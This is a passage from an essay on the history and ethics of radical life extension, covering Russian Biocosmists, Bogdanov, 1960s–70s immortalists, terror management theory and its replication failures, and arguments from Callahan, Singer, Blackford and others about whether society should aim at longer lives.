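In the *Biocosmist* essay, the "fathers" in the phrase "doctrine of the fathers" are the founders of anarchism, chiefly Bakunin, Kropotkin and Proudhon. The abstract of *The Immortality of Man and Bodily Transformations* (2019) instead takes the phrase as a reference to Fyodorov and his ancestors. Svyatogor complained that the founders of anarchism had expected a free society to emerge by itself once the old one fell, out of natural solidarity or a sense of justice. Their followers had tested this in Moscow and then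 in Ukraine, under the anarchist commander Nestor Makhno, and had failed in both places.

He also accused them of taking death for granted. He found it odd that anarchists who rejected every authority had never rebelled against "the authority of 'natural death'". He named Godwin among them, apparently unaware that Godwin had done so in the appendix to *Political Justice*.

Svyatogor rejected Fyodorov in a long footnote, for different reasons. He said that the Biocosmists had arrived at their ideas without knowledge of Fyodorov, although according to a biographical note printed with the English translation, Svyatogor took up the idea of immortality under Fyodorov's influence around 1913. He objected to Fyodorov's religion, his support for the tsar and the Orthodox Church, and his ideal of brotherhood. Svyatogor thought brotherhood uncreative because brothers don't choose their bond, and he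 preferred a collective of fellow workers.

They also disagreed about who should come first. Fyodorov began with the dead, because he thought humanity would never be whole without all its earlier generations and that the living could not become immortal without them. Svyatogor put immortality for the living first, then space travel, then resurrection. He argued that a body reassembled from the atoms it had at death could die again. This is a fair objection to literal reassembly, though Fyodorov also imagined synthesising new bodies that could survive on other planets.

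The order matters a great deal to anyone with a limited budget. Fyodorov's plan would spend everything on people who are already dead. The diversion objection applies fully to it, because the living who go without can still suffer. Svyatogor's plan would at least spend the money on people who are alive.

### Bogdanov's blood exchanges

Alexander Bogdanov (1873–1928), a physician and once Lenin's rival for the leadership of the Bolsheviks, wanted longer life and a more equal society to come at the same time. *A Martian Stranded on Earth* (2011), Nikolai Krementsov's book about him, describes the Martian society of Bogdanov's novels, in which free workers regularly exchange blood, rejuvenating themselves and forming a "physiological collective". Bogdanov called this a "comradely exchange of life". In 1926 he became the first director of a Soviet institute for blood transfusion.

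Two years later he exchanged blood with a critically ill student. The student recovered, but Bogdanov died. Burton (2013), who reviewed Krementsov's book, describes Bogdanov's research as flawed and superficial, and there is no good evidence that such exchanges lengthened anyone's life. Still, the plan avoids Fyodorov's circular problem, because comrades who shared their blood would not have to choose between solidarity and health.

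Bogdanov did not want life to go on for ever, because he thought it develops by one generation replacing the next. He made the case in his short story *Immortality Day* (1912), in which the chemist Fride discovers a formula that keeps the body young, and everybody takes it. A thousand years later the earth is a garden. Fride has mastered chemistry, sculpture, literature and music, has married eighteen times, and knows what his wife will say before she says it. His thoughts repeat themselves, and he begins to suspect that a brain with a finite number of cells can produce only a finite number of ideas. On the anniversary of his discovery he chains himself to a stake and burns himself to death.

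Bogdanov made Williams's argument about boredom in fiction some sixty years before Williams did. He also anticipated one reply. A younger chemist suggests renewing the brain's cells so that Fride can start afresh, and Fride answers that the renewed person would be somebody else. That may be true of a complete renewal, but it is less convincing against Greene's suggestion, in which old memories fade gradually, as people's memories already do.

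In the story, Bogdanov, a Marxist, also imagines political conflict continuing in a world without death. To prevent overpopulation, the law lets thirty of each woman's children stay on earth, and any others must leave for another planet when they reach maturity at five hundred. Fride's wife Anche wants a revolution that would keep the most gifted children at home and send the weak away. Fride refuses to help because he thinks that letting citizens decide who must leave would start a struggle for power that could destroy humanity.

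### Whether death causes injustice

All people die, whatever their society's property laws, so mortality can't explain why societies differ. Costa Ricans now live about as long as Danes, but Costa Rica has much greater income inequality and a murder rate many times higher.

Russian peasant communes, which Fyodorov admired, held land in common although their members died very young by modern standards. The Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land in 1917, and over the next several years war and famine cut Russian lives even shorter. Death therefore can't be the sole cause of property or of class conflict.

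Death might still be a background condition for injustice, something that must be present for injustice to happen but doesn't bring it about. Every house contains oxygen, so oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and its neighbour didn't, yet neither could burn without it. A Biocosmist could say the same of death and injustice. Comparing mortal societies can't refute this, so the question is whether people who never died would still treat one another unjustly.

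They probably would, because they would want the same good land and positions of power, and the people who held them would never leave. But some injustices depend on mortality. A tyrant who rules by threatening to kill people has less power over those who can't die, though prison and torture would still work. Svyatogor's immortals would be safe from such a threat because he counted on resurrection to undo any accidental death. People who had merely stopped ageing could still be killed, and they would have far more years to lose by resisting.

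Even if injustice couldn't exist without death, ending death might not be the best way to stop it. House fires can't burn without air, but people prevent them by repairing the wiring because that is much easier than removing the air.

Death is more plausible as one of several causes that make an injustice more likely or more severe. It might contribute through inheritance, which keeps fortunes within families. But inheritance also breaks up fortunes when several children divide them, and an owner who never died would never have to give one up.

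Condorcet's example of the family that loses its earner is clearer. A widow's pension can keep such a family out of poverty, which confirms that death isn't the only cause, but fewer deaths among working parents would also help. These deaths come mostly in early or middle adulthood, and they do the most damage where families have no savings or insurance. A person who dies at 85 rarely leaves young children behind. The sound part of the Russian argument therefore supports protecting adults in poor countries from infection, accidents and death in childbirth much more than it supports a campaign against ageing.

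## 1960s and 1970s: fear of death as the source of conflict, and how the idea was tested

Svyatogor claimed that fear of death sets people against one another, but he never explained how. American writers of the 1960s and 1970s offered explanations, and psychologists later designed experiments to test one of them.

The novelist Alan Harrington published *The Immortalist* in June 1969. In its opening sentence, he called death "an imposition on the human race, and no longer acceptable". According to Kirkus Reviews, Harrington thought several generations of determined research could end death if people gave up the fears that religion and philosophy had taught them. In *Conquista da morte*, Silverstein groups the book with Gerald Feinberg's *The Prometheus Project*, also from 1969, because both authors wanted a national effort like the Moon programme.

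Harrington expected the end of death to bring peace. Time's *Sit-In on Olympus*, a review of his book, summarises his reasoning. People fear extinction and long to live for ever, and the frustration makes them irrational and violent enough to destroy themselves. They also belittle those around them to feel a little more like gods. With unlimited time, they could explore every kind of love, work and play, and once contented they would no longer be a danger to themselves.

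Time's reviewer thought Harrington had presented a personal obsession rather than an argument that evidence could support or refute. But some evidence does bear on his theory. Young men have more years ahead of them than older people, yet they commit far more than their share of murders. Harrington could answer that even someone with sixty years left can't relax, knowing those years will run out. But then nobody could test the theory until ageing had ended.

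### Beyond left and right

F. M. Esfandiary, the son of an Iranian diplomat, worked for a United Nations commission on Palestine before he became a novelist in New York. In *Up-Wingers* (1973), he argued that the political left and right were both "resigned to humanity's basic predicament" and tried only to improve life within it (quoted in Thomas, *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*). He called his alternative "up". A short manifesto for his followers, reprinted in Mahmag's *FM2030- Esfandiary* (2006), calls ageing and death "our supreme tragedies".

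Left and right both take death for granted, arguing about wages, taxes and rights for people they assume will die at around eighty. But a party may have no policy on ending death because it thinks nobody can do it, and in 1973 nobody could. A party could fairly be blamed for resignation only if it refused to fund a promising line of research.

Esfandiary also did not ask governments to drop their other work until scientists had cured ageing. He wrote in the manifesto that rapid progress in any one area requires vigorous progress in all of them, and he looked forward to limitless food, energy and raw materials. Such abundance would weaken the objection that ageing research diverts resources from other problems, but the number of biologists and nurses would still be limited, and somebody would have to decide what they worked on.

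The book's proposals also raise the old political questions. In *Optimism One; Up-Wingers*, a review in Reason, the libertarian William Danks objects that Esfandiary wanted to abolish marriage, raise children collectively, ban competitive sport and have the United Nations plan new technology. Young adults might also have to deposit their sperm or eggs at a national centre. Danks calls the economic proposals state socialism with computers. Thomas, writing from an environmentalist position, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that "up" thinkers use technology to avoid questions about power. Both critics have a point, because many people want to marry and bring up their own children, and a society of immortals would still have to decide whether to let them.

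Esfandiary also underestimated how long old conflicts last. In September 1972 he wrote in *The New York Times* that the Arab-Israeli conflict had become a bore and that the young would outgrow it. The next day, Palestinian gunmen took Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics.

His medical forecasts were also wrong. In a 1981 article excerpted in Gizmodo's *Up-Wing Priorities (1981)*, he predicted that by about 2010 disease would not exist and death would be rare, accidental and reversible. He changed his name to FM-2030 because he expected to be alive for his hundredth birthday in 2030, but he died in 2000, aged 69. A government that had trusted his timetable and put off other reforms would have had neither those reforms nor an end to disease and ageing.

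### A reply from the left

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, whom the student left of the 1960s admired, had rejected resignation to death well before Esfandiary accused the left of it. His essay "The Ideology of Death" (1959), now in the collection *Philosophy, Psychoanalysis and Emancipation*, has much in common with the immortalists' position. Marcuse thought that Western philosophers had turned a biological fact into what gives life meaning. Plato's Socrates welcomes his execution as the start of a truer life, and Marcuse argued that this also concedes the state's right to kill him.

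Marcuse thought rulers benefit from this attitude. He wrote that "no domination is complete without the threat of death", whether the state kills by legal verdict, in war or by starvation. In his view, the threat works best if people believe death is justified, because they then accept toil and sacrifice and do not fight death "too much". He suspected that this belief also holds back medicine, because people stop trying to prolong life before reaching the limits of what is technically possible.

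But he did not conclude that society should conquer death first and deal with domination later. He argued that efforts to prolong life can succeed only if people want longer lives, which they will only if their lives are good in themselves and not just a means of earning a living. He thought life was still such a burden for much of humanity that the terror of death was probably important in keeping people going. If they lost that terror while their lives stayed the same, the result might be mass suicide.

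On this view, reform has to come first, or at least keep pace with medicine. Marcuse gave no evidence for the psychological claim, and it looks too strong, since people in very hard circumstances still go to great lengths to get medicine for themselves and their children. He is more convincing about power, since a longer life under a bad government gives that government more years of a person's labour and obedience.

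In *Eros and Civilization* (1955), Marcuse had already questioned Freud's idea of an inborn drive towards death, and suggested that civilisation may have instilled it. He also wrote that the real charge against civilisation is that people die in agony, or before they must and want to, not that they die. A government that took this seriously would first tackle pain, dangerous work, war and curable disease. Biostasis' *Herbert Marcuse on the ideology of death* recommends the 1959 essay to opponents of death, but says that Marcuse seems to have had no interest in scientific ways of overcoming it.

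### Becker's explanation of hostility

The anthropologist Ernest Becker gave the most detailed account of how fear of death could lead to conflict, in *The Denial of Death* (1973). He thought that people's knowledge that they will die would cripple them if it were always on their minds, so they use culture to keep it at a distance. A religion may promise literal survival, while a nation, a family firm or a political cause offers symbolic survival, because people who contribute to something lasting can feel that part of them will last. *Capital as Death Denial* (Hager, 2023) describes people constructing "cultural symbols intended to outlast the physical body".

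These beliefs protect people only while they have faith in them. People who live contentedly by a different creed are therefore disturbing, because their example suggests that one's own creed may be arbitrary. Believers find it more comfortable to decide that such people are stupid or wicked, and then to convert, humiliate or kill them.

Becker thus supplied the mechanism that Svyatogor's argument lacked. A defender of the precondition reply can argue that if people attack outsiders partly to protect themselves from the fear of death, then ending death would remove one motive for war and persecution.

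People who sincerely expect eternal life have fought one another for centuries, which is a difficulty for the theory that fear of death causes conflict. A follower of Becker can reply that heaven is a matter of faith, so unbelievers can cast doubt on it, whereas a medical cure for ageing would work whatever other people believed. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because both peaceful and violent believers fit it.

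In December 1973, when doctors thought Becker had only days to live, the philosopher Sam Keen interviewed him in hospital. Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski report in *The Worm at the Core* that Becker called his illness a test of everything he had written about death, and a chance to show "how one accepts his death". Unlike the immortalists, he hoped to face the fear of death rather than abolish death.

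Becker's theory also gives a reason to distrust campaigns against death. They offer members a cause, a community and a promise of survival, which Becker thought people seek from a church. Ever Not Quite's *And Death Shall Have No Dominion* interprets Bryan Johnson's Don't Die movement as a new form of death denial. This may explain why people join, but it has no bearing on whether the research will work.

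### The judges and the prostitute

In the 1980s the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski turned Becker's ideas into terror management theory. They reasoned that if people rely on their values for protection against the fear of death, a reminder of death should make them cling to those values more tightly, and so be harsher towards people who break the rules and more generous towards people who uphold them.

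Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989) first tested this in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory*, with 22 municipal court judges in a large city in the American Southwest. They told the judges that the study was about personality and bail decisions, and gave each a packet of questionnaires. Half the packets also had two questions about death, one on the emotions that the thought of their own death aroused and one on what would happen to them as they physically died. Every judge then read the same case file about a woman accused of prostitution and set her bail.

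The judges who had written about death set bail at $455 on average, and the others at $50. The two groups reported similar moods, so the researchers doubted that the first group had set higher bail just because the questions upset them.

They repeated the experiment with students, first asking them what they thought of prostitution. They then compared the third who disapproved most with the third who disapproved least.

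| Who set the bail | After writing about death | Without the death questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $455 | $50 |
| Students who disapproved of prostitution | $414 | $78 |
| Students who were more tolerant of it | $146 | $118 |

The reminder of death made a clear difference only to students who already disapproved. It didn't make students dislike the experimenter who handed out the questions. In a third experiment, students who had thought about death recommended a larger reward for a woman who had risked her safety to report a violent mugger. *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II* (Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues, 1990) extended the method from rule-breakers to people who support or threaten one's view of the world, which brought it closer to the conflicts between groups that Becker had in mind.

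These results suggested that people who think about death become more attached to whatever they already value, which need not make them hostile. Someone who values mercy might become more merciful. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* pools 64 results on a related idea, that the effect of a reminder of death depends on which social norm people have in mind. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and it shrank when the researchers corrected for unpublished failures. If the idea is right, reformers could reduce hostility by changing what a society admires, without waiting for an end to death.

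### Repeating the experiment

The original experiments were small, with about eleven judges in each group, so only a very large difference would have stood out from chance. If psychologists run many small experiments and journals mostly publish the successes, the published effect will look large and reliable even if the true effect is small or doesn't exist. This publication bias is a serious worry for a theory with hundreds of published successes.

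*Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes a much larger test, in which 21 American laboratories repeated one of the theory's standard experiments, a 1994 study, with more than 2,200 people. Participants wrote about death or something else, then rated two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. In the original experiment, thinking about death had increased people's preference for the patriotic writer. To find out whether expertise mattered, the organisers had some laboratories follow advice from the original researchers while the others worked from the published article.

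Neither set of laboratories found the effect. Across all of them, the death reminder changed people's preferences by only about 0.07 of a standard deviation, too little to distinguish from zero. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reanalyses the data under many assumptions, and most versions counted against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failures to replicate the effect, one with 101 people in Norway and one with 784 in the United States.

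Defenders of the theory can argue that the timing may have hidden an effect. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original researchers had said that they would not run the study then. The election may already have made people defensive about their country. But that would mean one election was enough to hide any effect of people's thoughts of their own deaths, which is awkward for a theory that makes death so important.

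A less likely explanation is that the reminders failed to bring death to mind. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people in 22 laboratories in 11 countries and found that such reminders do make death-related thoughts come to mind more easily. The study did not measure hostility, so it supports the early step in the theory but does not test the disputed step about hostility.

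Many Labs 4 repeated only one experiment. In *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), Chen, Benjamin and colleagues reviewed the whole literature, between 643 and 825 studies depending on the analysis. The average group in these studies had about 28 people. Several statistical corrections for publication bias gave conflicting results, and the reviewers concluded that some of the studies had probably detected a real effect but that many individual findings may be spurious. They estimated that an exact repeat of a typical successful study would succeed only 19 to 25 percent of the time.

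Chen and colleagues advise anyone planning a new test to expect a correlation of 0.18, meaning the reminder of death would account for about 3 percent of the variation in people's responses. This effect is much smaller than the one found in judges, who set bail nine times higher after such a reminder.

Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) reaches a harsher conclusion from the same data. It uses the strength of the published successes to estimate that 11 percent of all the experiments, including unpublished ones, would have succeeded, with a plausible range of 5 to 21 percent. By the usual standard, 5 percent would succeed by chance alone if there were no real effects, so the estimate doesn't rule out that every published success was a false alarm. The top of the range allows for some real effects, and fifteen studies had results too strong for chance to explain, although errors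 or fraud might account for them.

The experimental case for Becker is therefore weak, and any effect of the reminders is probably small. But the experiments could never test the immortalists' claim directly, because every participant, reminded or not, knew that they would die, and Becker thought the fear of death always affected people, even when they were unaware of it. His supporters can still argue that two questions on a form add little to a lifelong fear, but they can no longer claim that psychologists have shown this fear to cause hostility.

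### More years to lose

Even if the effect were real and large, ending ageing might not remove it, because ageless people could still be killed. The judges' two questions would still make sense to them, and the answers might be more frightening.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar predicts in *Humanity's End* (2010) that fear of death could dominate the lives of ageless people. Today a film at the cinema is worth the tiny risk of a fatal crash on the drive there, but a person with centuries ahead has far more to lose and will enjoy the film no more than anyone else. Agar expects ageless people to give up swimming in the sea, climbing and skiing, and to stay indoors. Even Aubrey de Grey has suggested that a society without ageing would outlaw driving.

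If the drive to the film and back carries a one in ten million chance of death, a person who expects to live another fifty years loses, on average, less than three minutes of life by going. A person who expects another hundred years loses about five minutes, and one who expects another 2,000 years loses an hour and three quarters, about the length of the film. Agar's worry therefore applies much more to the end of ageing than to modest life extension.

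Bhattacharya and Simpson (2014), in *Life in Over-abundance*, reply that people don't weigh risks this way. Most people ignore very small risks and believe they drive better than average. If people feared death in proportion to the years they stood to lose, the young would be the most cautious, but surveys find that people become less willing to take risks as they age. Even a perfectly rational person, they add, would lose a great deal by spending centuries indoors. Roads are also getting safer. Deaths per mile in the United States are about a fifth of what they were in 1950, and another fivefold fall would cut the ageless person's expected loss of life from the trip to about twenty minutes. The treatment would probably need regular repetition, so anyone who still found the anxiety unbearable could stop having it.

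The reply works well against Agar, but it doesn't help an immortalist who relies on Becker. If people mostly ignore the risk of death, fear of it is unlikely to be the main reason they fight. If fear does drive them to fight and grows with the number of years at stake, we would expect ageless people to defend their nations and creeds more fiercely than we do.

The immortalist could reply that people dread the certainty of decline and death by about age 100, and hardly mind a small risk each year. Many people may well feel that way. But in all the experiments, researchers asked people about death itself, and none compared the fear of ageing with the fear of a sudden accident.

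## From 1987: the case that society should not aim at longer lives

Harrington and Esfandiary blamed other people for resigning themselves to death. In 1987 the American bioethicist Daniel Callahan argued that old people should accept it, and that governments should stop paying to postpone it. He was responding to the rising cost of medical care for the old, but he thought the question would need an answer even if money were plentiful. Other philosophers have since argued that society has no reason to aim at longer lives, even if a drug that slowed ageing were cheap and available to everyone.

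### Callahan's natural lifespan

Callahan directed the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York, and made his case in *Setting Limits*. *Allocation and Aging* (Johnson, 1988) reviews its argument. Callahan considered a natural lifespan complete once people have had the chance to work, love, raise a family and pursue their ideals, and have met their obligations to others. He thought most people reach this point in their late seventies or early eighties. He wanted the government to help everyone get that far, and afterwards to pay for the relief of suffering but not for technology that prolongs life. As an exception, it could pay for emergency treatment for old people who were still vigorous and alert.

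Callahan (2003), in *Is Research a Moral Obligation?*, applied the idea to research budgets. The American government counted deaths before 65 as premature, and Callahan thought 70 was becoming a more plausible line. He wanted the government to reduce, but not end, research on diseases whose average victim dies after that age, and to move the money to diseases that mostly kill earlier. Cancer would get less, while dementia, arthritis, osteoporosis and failing sight and hearing would get more because they spoil old age. He opposed any public funding for research meant to extend lives well beyond the life expectancy of the longest-lived countries. Companies could attempt it, but he wanted society to press them to stop unless they joined a national effort to plan for the consequences.

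The rule about averages is a poor way to achieve Callahan's own aim. Suppose one disease kills a million people a year at an average age of 75, and a fifth of them die before 70, while a rarer disease kills 50,000 people a year, all of them young. The rule would move money from the first disease to the second, although the first causes four times as many premature deaths. The same problem arises with ageing research, because a drug that slowed ageing would add most of its years after 70 but would also help some people who now die at 60.

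Callahan also argued that a war on death has no natural end, because whatever disease researchers conquer, people will die of another. That is true, but he also noted that people think poverty is worth fighting even though they don't expect to abolish it. He added that he had been to many funerals of very old people and never heard anyone lament the possibilities they had lost. Mourners, however, judge a death by the lifespan they are used to. If most people lived to 120, they would probably lament a death at 85. Johnson similarly argues that the age limit in *Setting Limits* looks arbitrary, since Callahan seems to have taken it from the life expectancy of his time and would presumably have set it lower a century earlier.

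He challenged the precondition reply most directly by arguing that no current social problem, from education and jobs to the environment, "can be blamed on too low an average life expectancy". He had in mind rich countries, where life expectancy was approaching 80 and few young children lost a parent. The claim is plausible there, so it is up to defenders of life extension to name a problem that longer lives would solve.

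Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, valued mortality for its effect on character. Callahan's book quotes his view that people who accept that their lives are finite can focus on living well rather than merely on staying alive. But a person who could expect to reach 150 would still be mortal and have the same reason to reflect on it. Kass's argument is much stronger against the wish to live for ever than against any particular lifespan.

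### Fair innings

Callahan set one limit for everybody, whereas the fair innings argument, named after a batsman's turn at cricket, compares people with one another. In *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), the British health economist Alan Williams described the feeling behind the argument, that people who fall short of a normal span, perhaps seventy years, have a grievance and people who exceed it are "living on borrowed time". Williams held that this requires society to favour the young more strongly than efficiency alone would.

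Suppose one research project would save 500,000 infants, who would each live another 60 years, and another would give three more years to 10 million people who have already reached 80. Each project adds 30 million years of life, so someone who only wants to maximise years of life has no reason to prefer either, but a supporter of fair innings would choose the infants. *QALYs and ageism* (2000) explains how Williams built fair innings into the economists' usual measure, the quality-adjusted life-year or QALY, which counts a year for less if health is poor. He gave each QALY a weight that falls as people age, because those who have survived longer can expect a larger lifetime total.

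Williams (2001), in *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, proposed measuring the weights by asking the public. Respondents consider two groups of equal size, one with a life expectancy of 78 and the other of 73. One policy gives everybody two more years. Another, at the same cost, gives four years to the worse-off group and nothing to the other. The total is the same, so anyone who cares about inequality will choose the second. The researcher then makes the second policy less generous. People who still choose it when it offers three years must value a year for the worse-off group at least twice as highly as a year for the others. Some might choose it even when it offers only two years, which is no more than the worse-off group would get under the first policy, and so deny the better-off group two years purely to narrow the gap.

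John Harris, the bioethicist who argued that saving a life only ever delays a death, set out a version of fair innings in 1985 but later attacked it. In *Intimations of Immortality*, Harris (2002) pointed out that Nelson Mandela was past seventy when he left prison, so a strict fair innings rule would have written off the most important years of his life. Harris also thought that few people see life as a race with a finishing line, and that most see it as more like a village that grows into a town and keeps changing.

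His other objection concerns treatments that work indefinitely. Doctors could limit an ageless person's life only by killing them or by building a delayed death into the treatment, which he considered the same thing. This is a strong objection to using fair innings to cut short lives that medicine has already extended, but it has no force against using it to set research budgets, because a government does not kill anyone by declining to fund a drug.

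Slower ageing would also change what counts as a normal lifespan. *The fair innings argument and increasing life spans* (2008) bases the idea of a normal span on the biological limit set by ageing, and concludes that the argument will fail once medicine can move that limit. But Williams's version would survive, because it depends on an aversion to inequality. If most people lived to 150, those who died at 80 would have a grievance, and fair innings would be a reason to give the treatment to everybody. The argument concerns who should gain years first, and sets no limit on how many years anyone should have.

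Some health authorities have used the idea, though only to choose between patients. *Systemising triage* reports that when patients had similar clinical priority, intensive-care guidelines for COVID-19 in Australia and New Zealand put the younger ones first because they had lived through fewer stages of life. Canadian and Pakistani guidelines suggested something similar, while Belgium and Spain explicitly rejected the criterion.

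### Singer's arithmetic

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer objected to life extension on behalf of people who do not yet exist, in a paper published in Ludwig's 1991 collection *Life span extension*. The philosopher Russell Blackford, who became his main critic on this point, describes Singer's scenario in an article for the IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technologies. A drug slows ageing from middle age and raises the average lifespan from about 75 years to about 150. In the extra years people are as healthy as those in their sixties and seventies are now, but they are slightly less happy because life has lost some of its freshness. Singer accepted the limit on population that worried Malthus's successors and assumed that governments would enforce it. Doubling lifespans would therefore halve the number of people who could be born later.

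Suppose an island has room for 500 people at a time, and a good year of life is worth 10 units of wellbeing. Without the drug, 1,000 people live there over 150 years, in two successive generations of 500, and each person lives for 75 years. With the drug, 500 people live for 150 years each, and each year in the second half of their lives is worth 9 units.

| Scenario over 150 years | Number of people | Wellbeing in each life | Total wellbeing |
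|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 1,000 | 750 | 750,000 |
| Drug, added years worth 9 | 500 | 1,425 | 712,500 |
| Drug, added years worth 10 | 500 | 1,500 | 750,000 |
| Drug, added years worth 11 | 500 | 1,575 | 787,500 |
| Drug, added years worth 9, no limit on population | 1,000 | 1,425 | 1,425,000 |

In Singer's case, shown in the second row, each person's life is nearly twice as good, but the total falls by 5 percent. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, regardless of who has it, so it implies that society should not develop the drug.

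The result depends on two assumptions, and small changes to either reverse it. The first is that the added years are worse than the earlier ones. If they are equally good, the totals are equal, and if they are better, the total is higher with the drug. Blackford notes that another philosopher, Mark Walker, doubted that people with very long lives would be happier in their first 75 years than in their second. The second assumption is a strict limit on population. With the added years still worth 9, the total is higher with the drug if the island can hold at least 527 people instead of 500. If there is no limit and as many people are born as before, the total nearly doubles.

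The calculation also leaves out the effect of each death on other people. The island without the drug has 500 more deaths. If five relatives each live at 7 instead of 10 for five years after a death, their grief removes 75 units. Over 500 deaths, the loss is 37,500 units, which equals the drug's disadvantage. But births also bring joy to families, and the island with the drug has half as many.

In *The Life Extension Puzzle (continued)*, Kazez (2010) questions whether the longer life is better even for the person who lives it. People who grew up without siblings and could have only one child might lose some of the happiness of their first 75 years. She thinks many people would prefer a shorter life with higher peaks to a long, mildly pleasant one. If so, the second row overstates the value of the longer lives, and the drug does worse.

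Singer later became friendlier to life extension. Singer (2012) asked again whether fewer people with longer lives would be better than more people with shorter ones, and suggested one reason to think so is that only those who are born "know what death deprives them of". He also argued that even a small chance of success made anti-ageing research a better bet than some far better-funded areas of medicine. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Peter Singer's Raging Inconsistency* (2012) accuses him of contradicting his other views about people not yet conceived. There is at least a clear tension with his own earlier argument, because the total view counts the happiness those people would have had, whether or not they could ever miss it.

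In *How much life does a man need?*, Gregory Lewis gives a version of the argument that holds even if the added years are excellent. Lewis is a prioritarian, meaning he thinks a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less. A person who has had 75 good years already has a lot, so another 75 would do more good as someone else's whole life. One simple way to express this is to value each life at the square root of its wellbeing. The 75 years added by the drug would then have to be three times as good as the first 75 to do as much good as a new life of 75 such years.

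This argument also counts against lives of ordinary length. By the same formula, 1,500 islanders who lived to 50 would be better than 1,000 who lived to 75. Lewis considers this worry and concludes that the ideal lifespan is plausibly shorter than our natural one. Most people would take that conclusion as a sign that the premises are flawed.

### MacLean on the value of extra years

In *Longevity*, which he wrote in 2005, the American philosopher Douglas MacLean (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without adding up wellbeing. He compares two worlds with the same constant population, in which everyone is healthy and dies quickly. People live to 80 in one and to 100 in the other. Over five centuries, a population of 1,000 would include 6,250 lives in the first world and 5,000 in the second. The total number of years lived is the same, as in the third row of the table, but MacLean thinks the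 world of shorter lives is probably better because more young people and immigrants arrive with new ideas.

MacLean gives the extra twenty years little value because he separates having an interest in living longer from having a more valuable life. An old person in good health may reasonably want more years and enjoy them. But if Uncle Joe and Aunt Tillie both had full and happy lives, he argues, nobody would think Tillie's was better because it lasted six years longer, just as nobody would think a friend's life was less good because of a bad toothache twenty years ago. Late achievements can add value, as the flower paintings Manet made while dying added to his work, but MacLean thinks such cases are rare. He concludes that countries like the United States and Britain waste money when they try to lengthen normal lives.

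The toothache example is a problem for his argument. If a toothache has no effect on the value of a life, then neither does curing it, yet almost everyone thinks public money for dentists is well spent. Governments also pay for parks, pain relief and many other things that make people's days better without changing how anyone would sum up their lives. Extra years of good health could be worth funding for the same reason.

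MacLean's argument is also weaker against radical life extension, for a reason he gives himself. He compares a full life to a two-week holiday in Spain, which a third week would not improve, but he allows that three months or a year there would be a different kind of trip, with different goals. A life of 300 years might similarly be a different kind of life. MacLean restricts his case to an additional fifty years at most, and more likely twenty.

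### Blackford's reply to the total view

Blackford accepts all of Singer's assumptions and still recommends the drug. He thinks the right question is which policy a benevolent person would choose, and that such a person would care how well lives go, not how many there are. *Bailey on the life extension debate* (Blackford, 2010) quotes an example from a discussion of his work, in which a god can create either a billion people with an average happiness of 6 out of 10 or six billion with an average of 1.5. The second world has more total happiness, 9 billion units against 6 billion, but Blackford expects a benevolent god to create the first.

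Most people will probably agree with him about the two worlds, but it is harder to explain why wellbeing should add up over the years of one life but not across different lives. A natural answer is that a person who lives 150 years benefits from all of them, whereas nobody experiences the combined happiness of 1,000 separate people.

Blackford's test also has an awkward consequence. If 500 people who live 150 years are better than 1,000 who live 75, then 250 people who live 300 years should be better still, provided each life keeps improving. Repeating this step often enough leaves the island with a handful of inhabitants who live for tens of thousands of years. Blackford can stop before that point because he thinks we value several things, among them art, knowledge and complex cultures, which a handful of people could not sustain. But he then has to say how much of these other goods we should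 give up for longer lives, and he can't work that out from benevolence alone.

### People who are already alive

Some defenders of life extension deny that people who never exist count at all. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If the first 500 people on the island take the drug, each gains 675 units of wellbeing, and the 500 who would have replaced them lose nothing because they never exist. Harris agreed that choosing not to create a future generation harms nobody. *The ethics case for longevity science* (2026) gives existing people priority over "abstractions" and demands that opponents of the research justify preventable suffering. Nick Bostrom also relied on a person-affecting view in a 2026 argument about how soon to build advanced AI.

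The view makes it hard to explain what we owe to later generations. Harris said that we have as much reason to avoid putting slow poison in the water, which will kill people a century from now, as to avoid fast poison. The victims could complain that without the poison they would have lived longer. But suppose one generation exhausts the soil and the forests to live well. That policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so eventually everyone alive is someone who would not have existed under a more careful policy. If their lives are poor but still worth living, the waste has not made any of them worse off, and someone who holds a strict person-affecting view can't explain what was wrong with it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

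Lewis adds that the view can go round in circles. Imagine three possible worlds, each with two people:

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 2 | 1 | does not exist |
| World 2 | does not exist | 2 | 1 |
| World 3 | 1 | does not exist | 2 |

Only Ben exists in both World 1 and World 2, and he is better off in World 2, so World 2 is better. In the same way, World 3 is better than World 2 because Clara is better off there, and World 1 is better than World 3 because Anna is, so no world is best. With slightly different numbers, a person who follows the view can take a series of steps that each seem to be an improvement and end in a world that is worse for everyone who lived in the first.

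A compromise would count future people but give some extra weight to those who already exist. Lewis shows that the circles reappear even if the extra weight is small. He also concedes that the total view has a serious fault, since it can rank an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Blackford's two worlds are a mild case of this. Every theory leads to such results, so it would be unwise to reject life extension on Singer's arithmetic alone, or to dismiss the interests of future people because they do not exist yet.

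Even a strict person-affecting view would not support the priority claim. It gives a government a reason to develop Singer's drug if the only losers are people who will never exist. But a five-year-old with malaria and people who cannot afford food already exist, and on this view their claims count as much as those of an 80-year-old who wants another 75 years.

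## From 2005: the case that ending ageing is urgent

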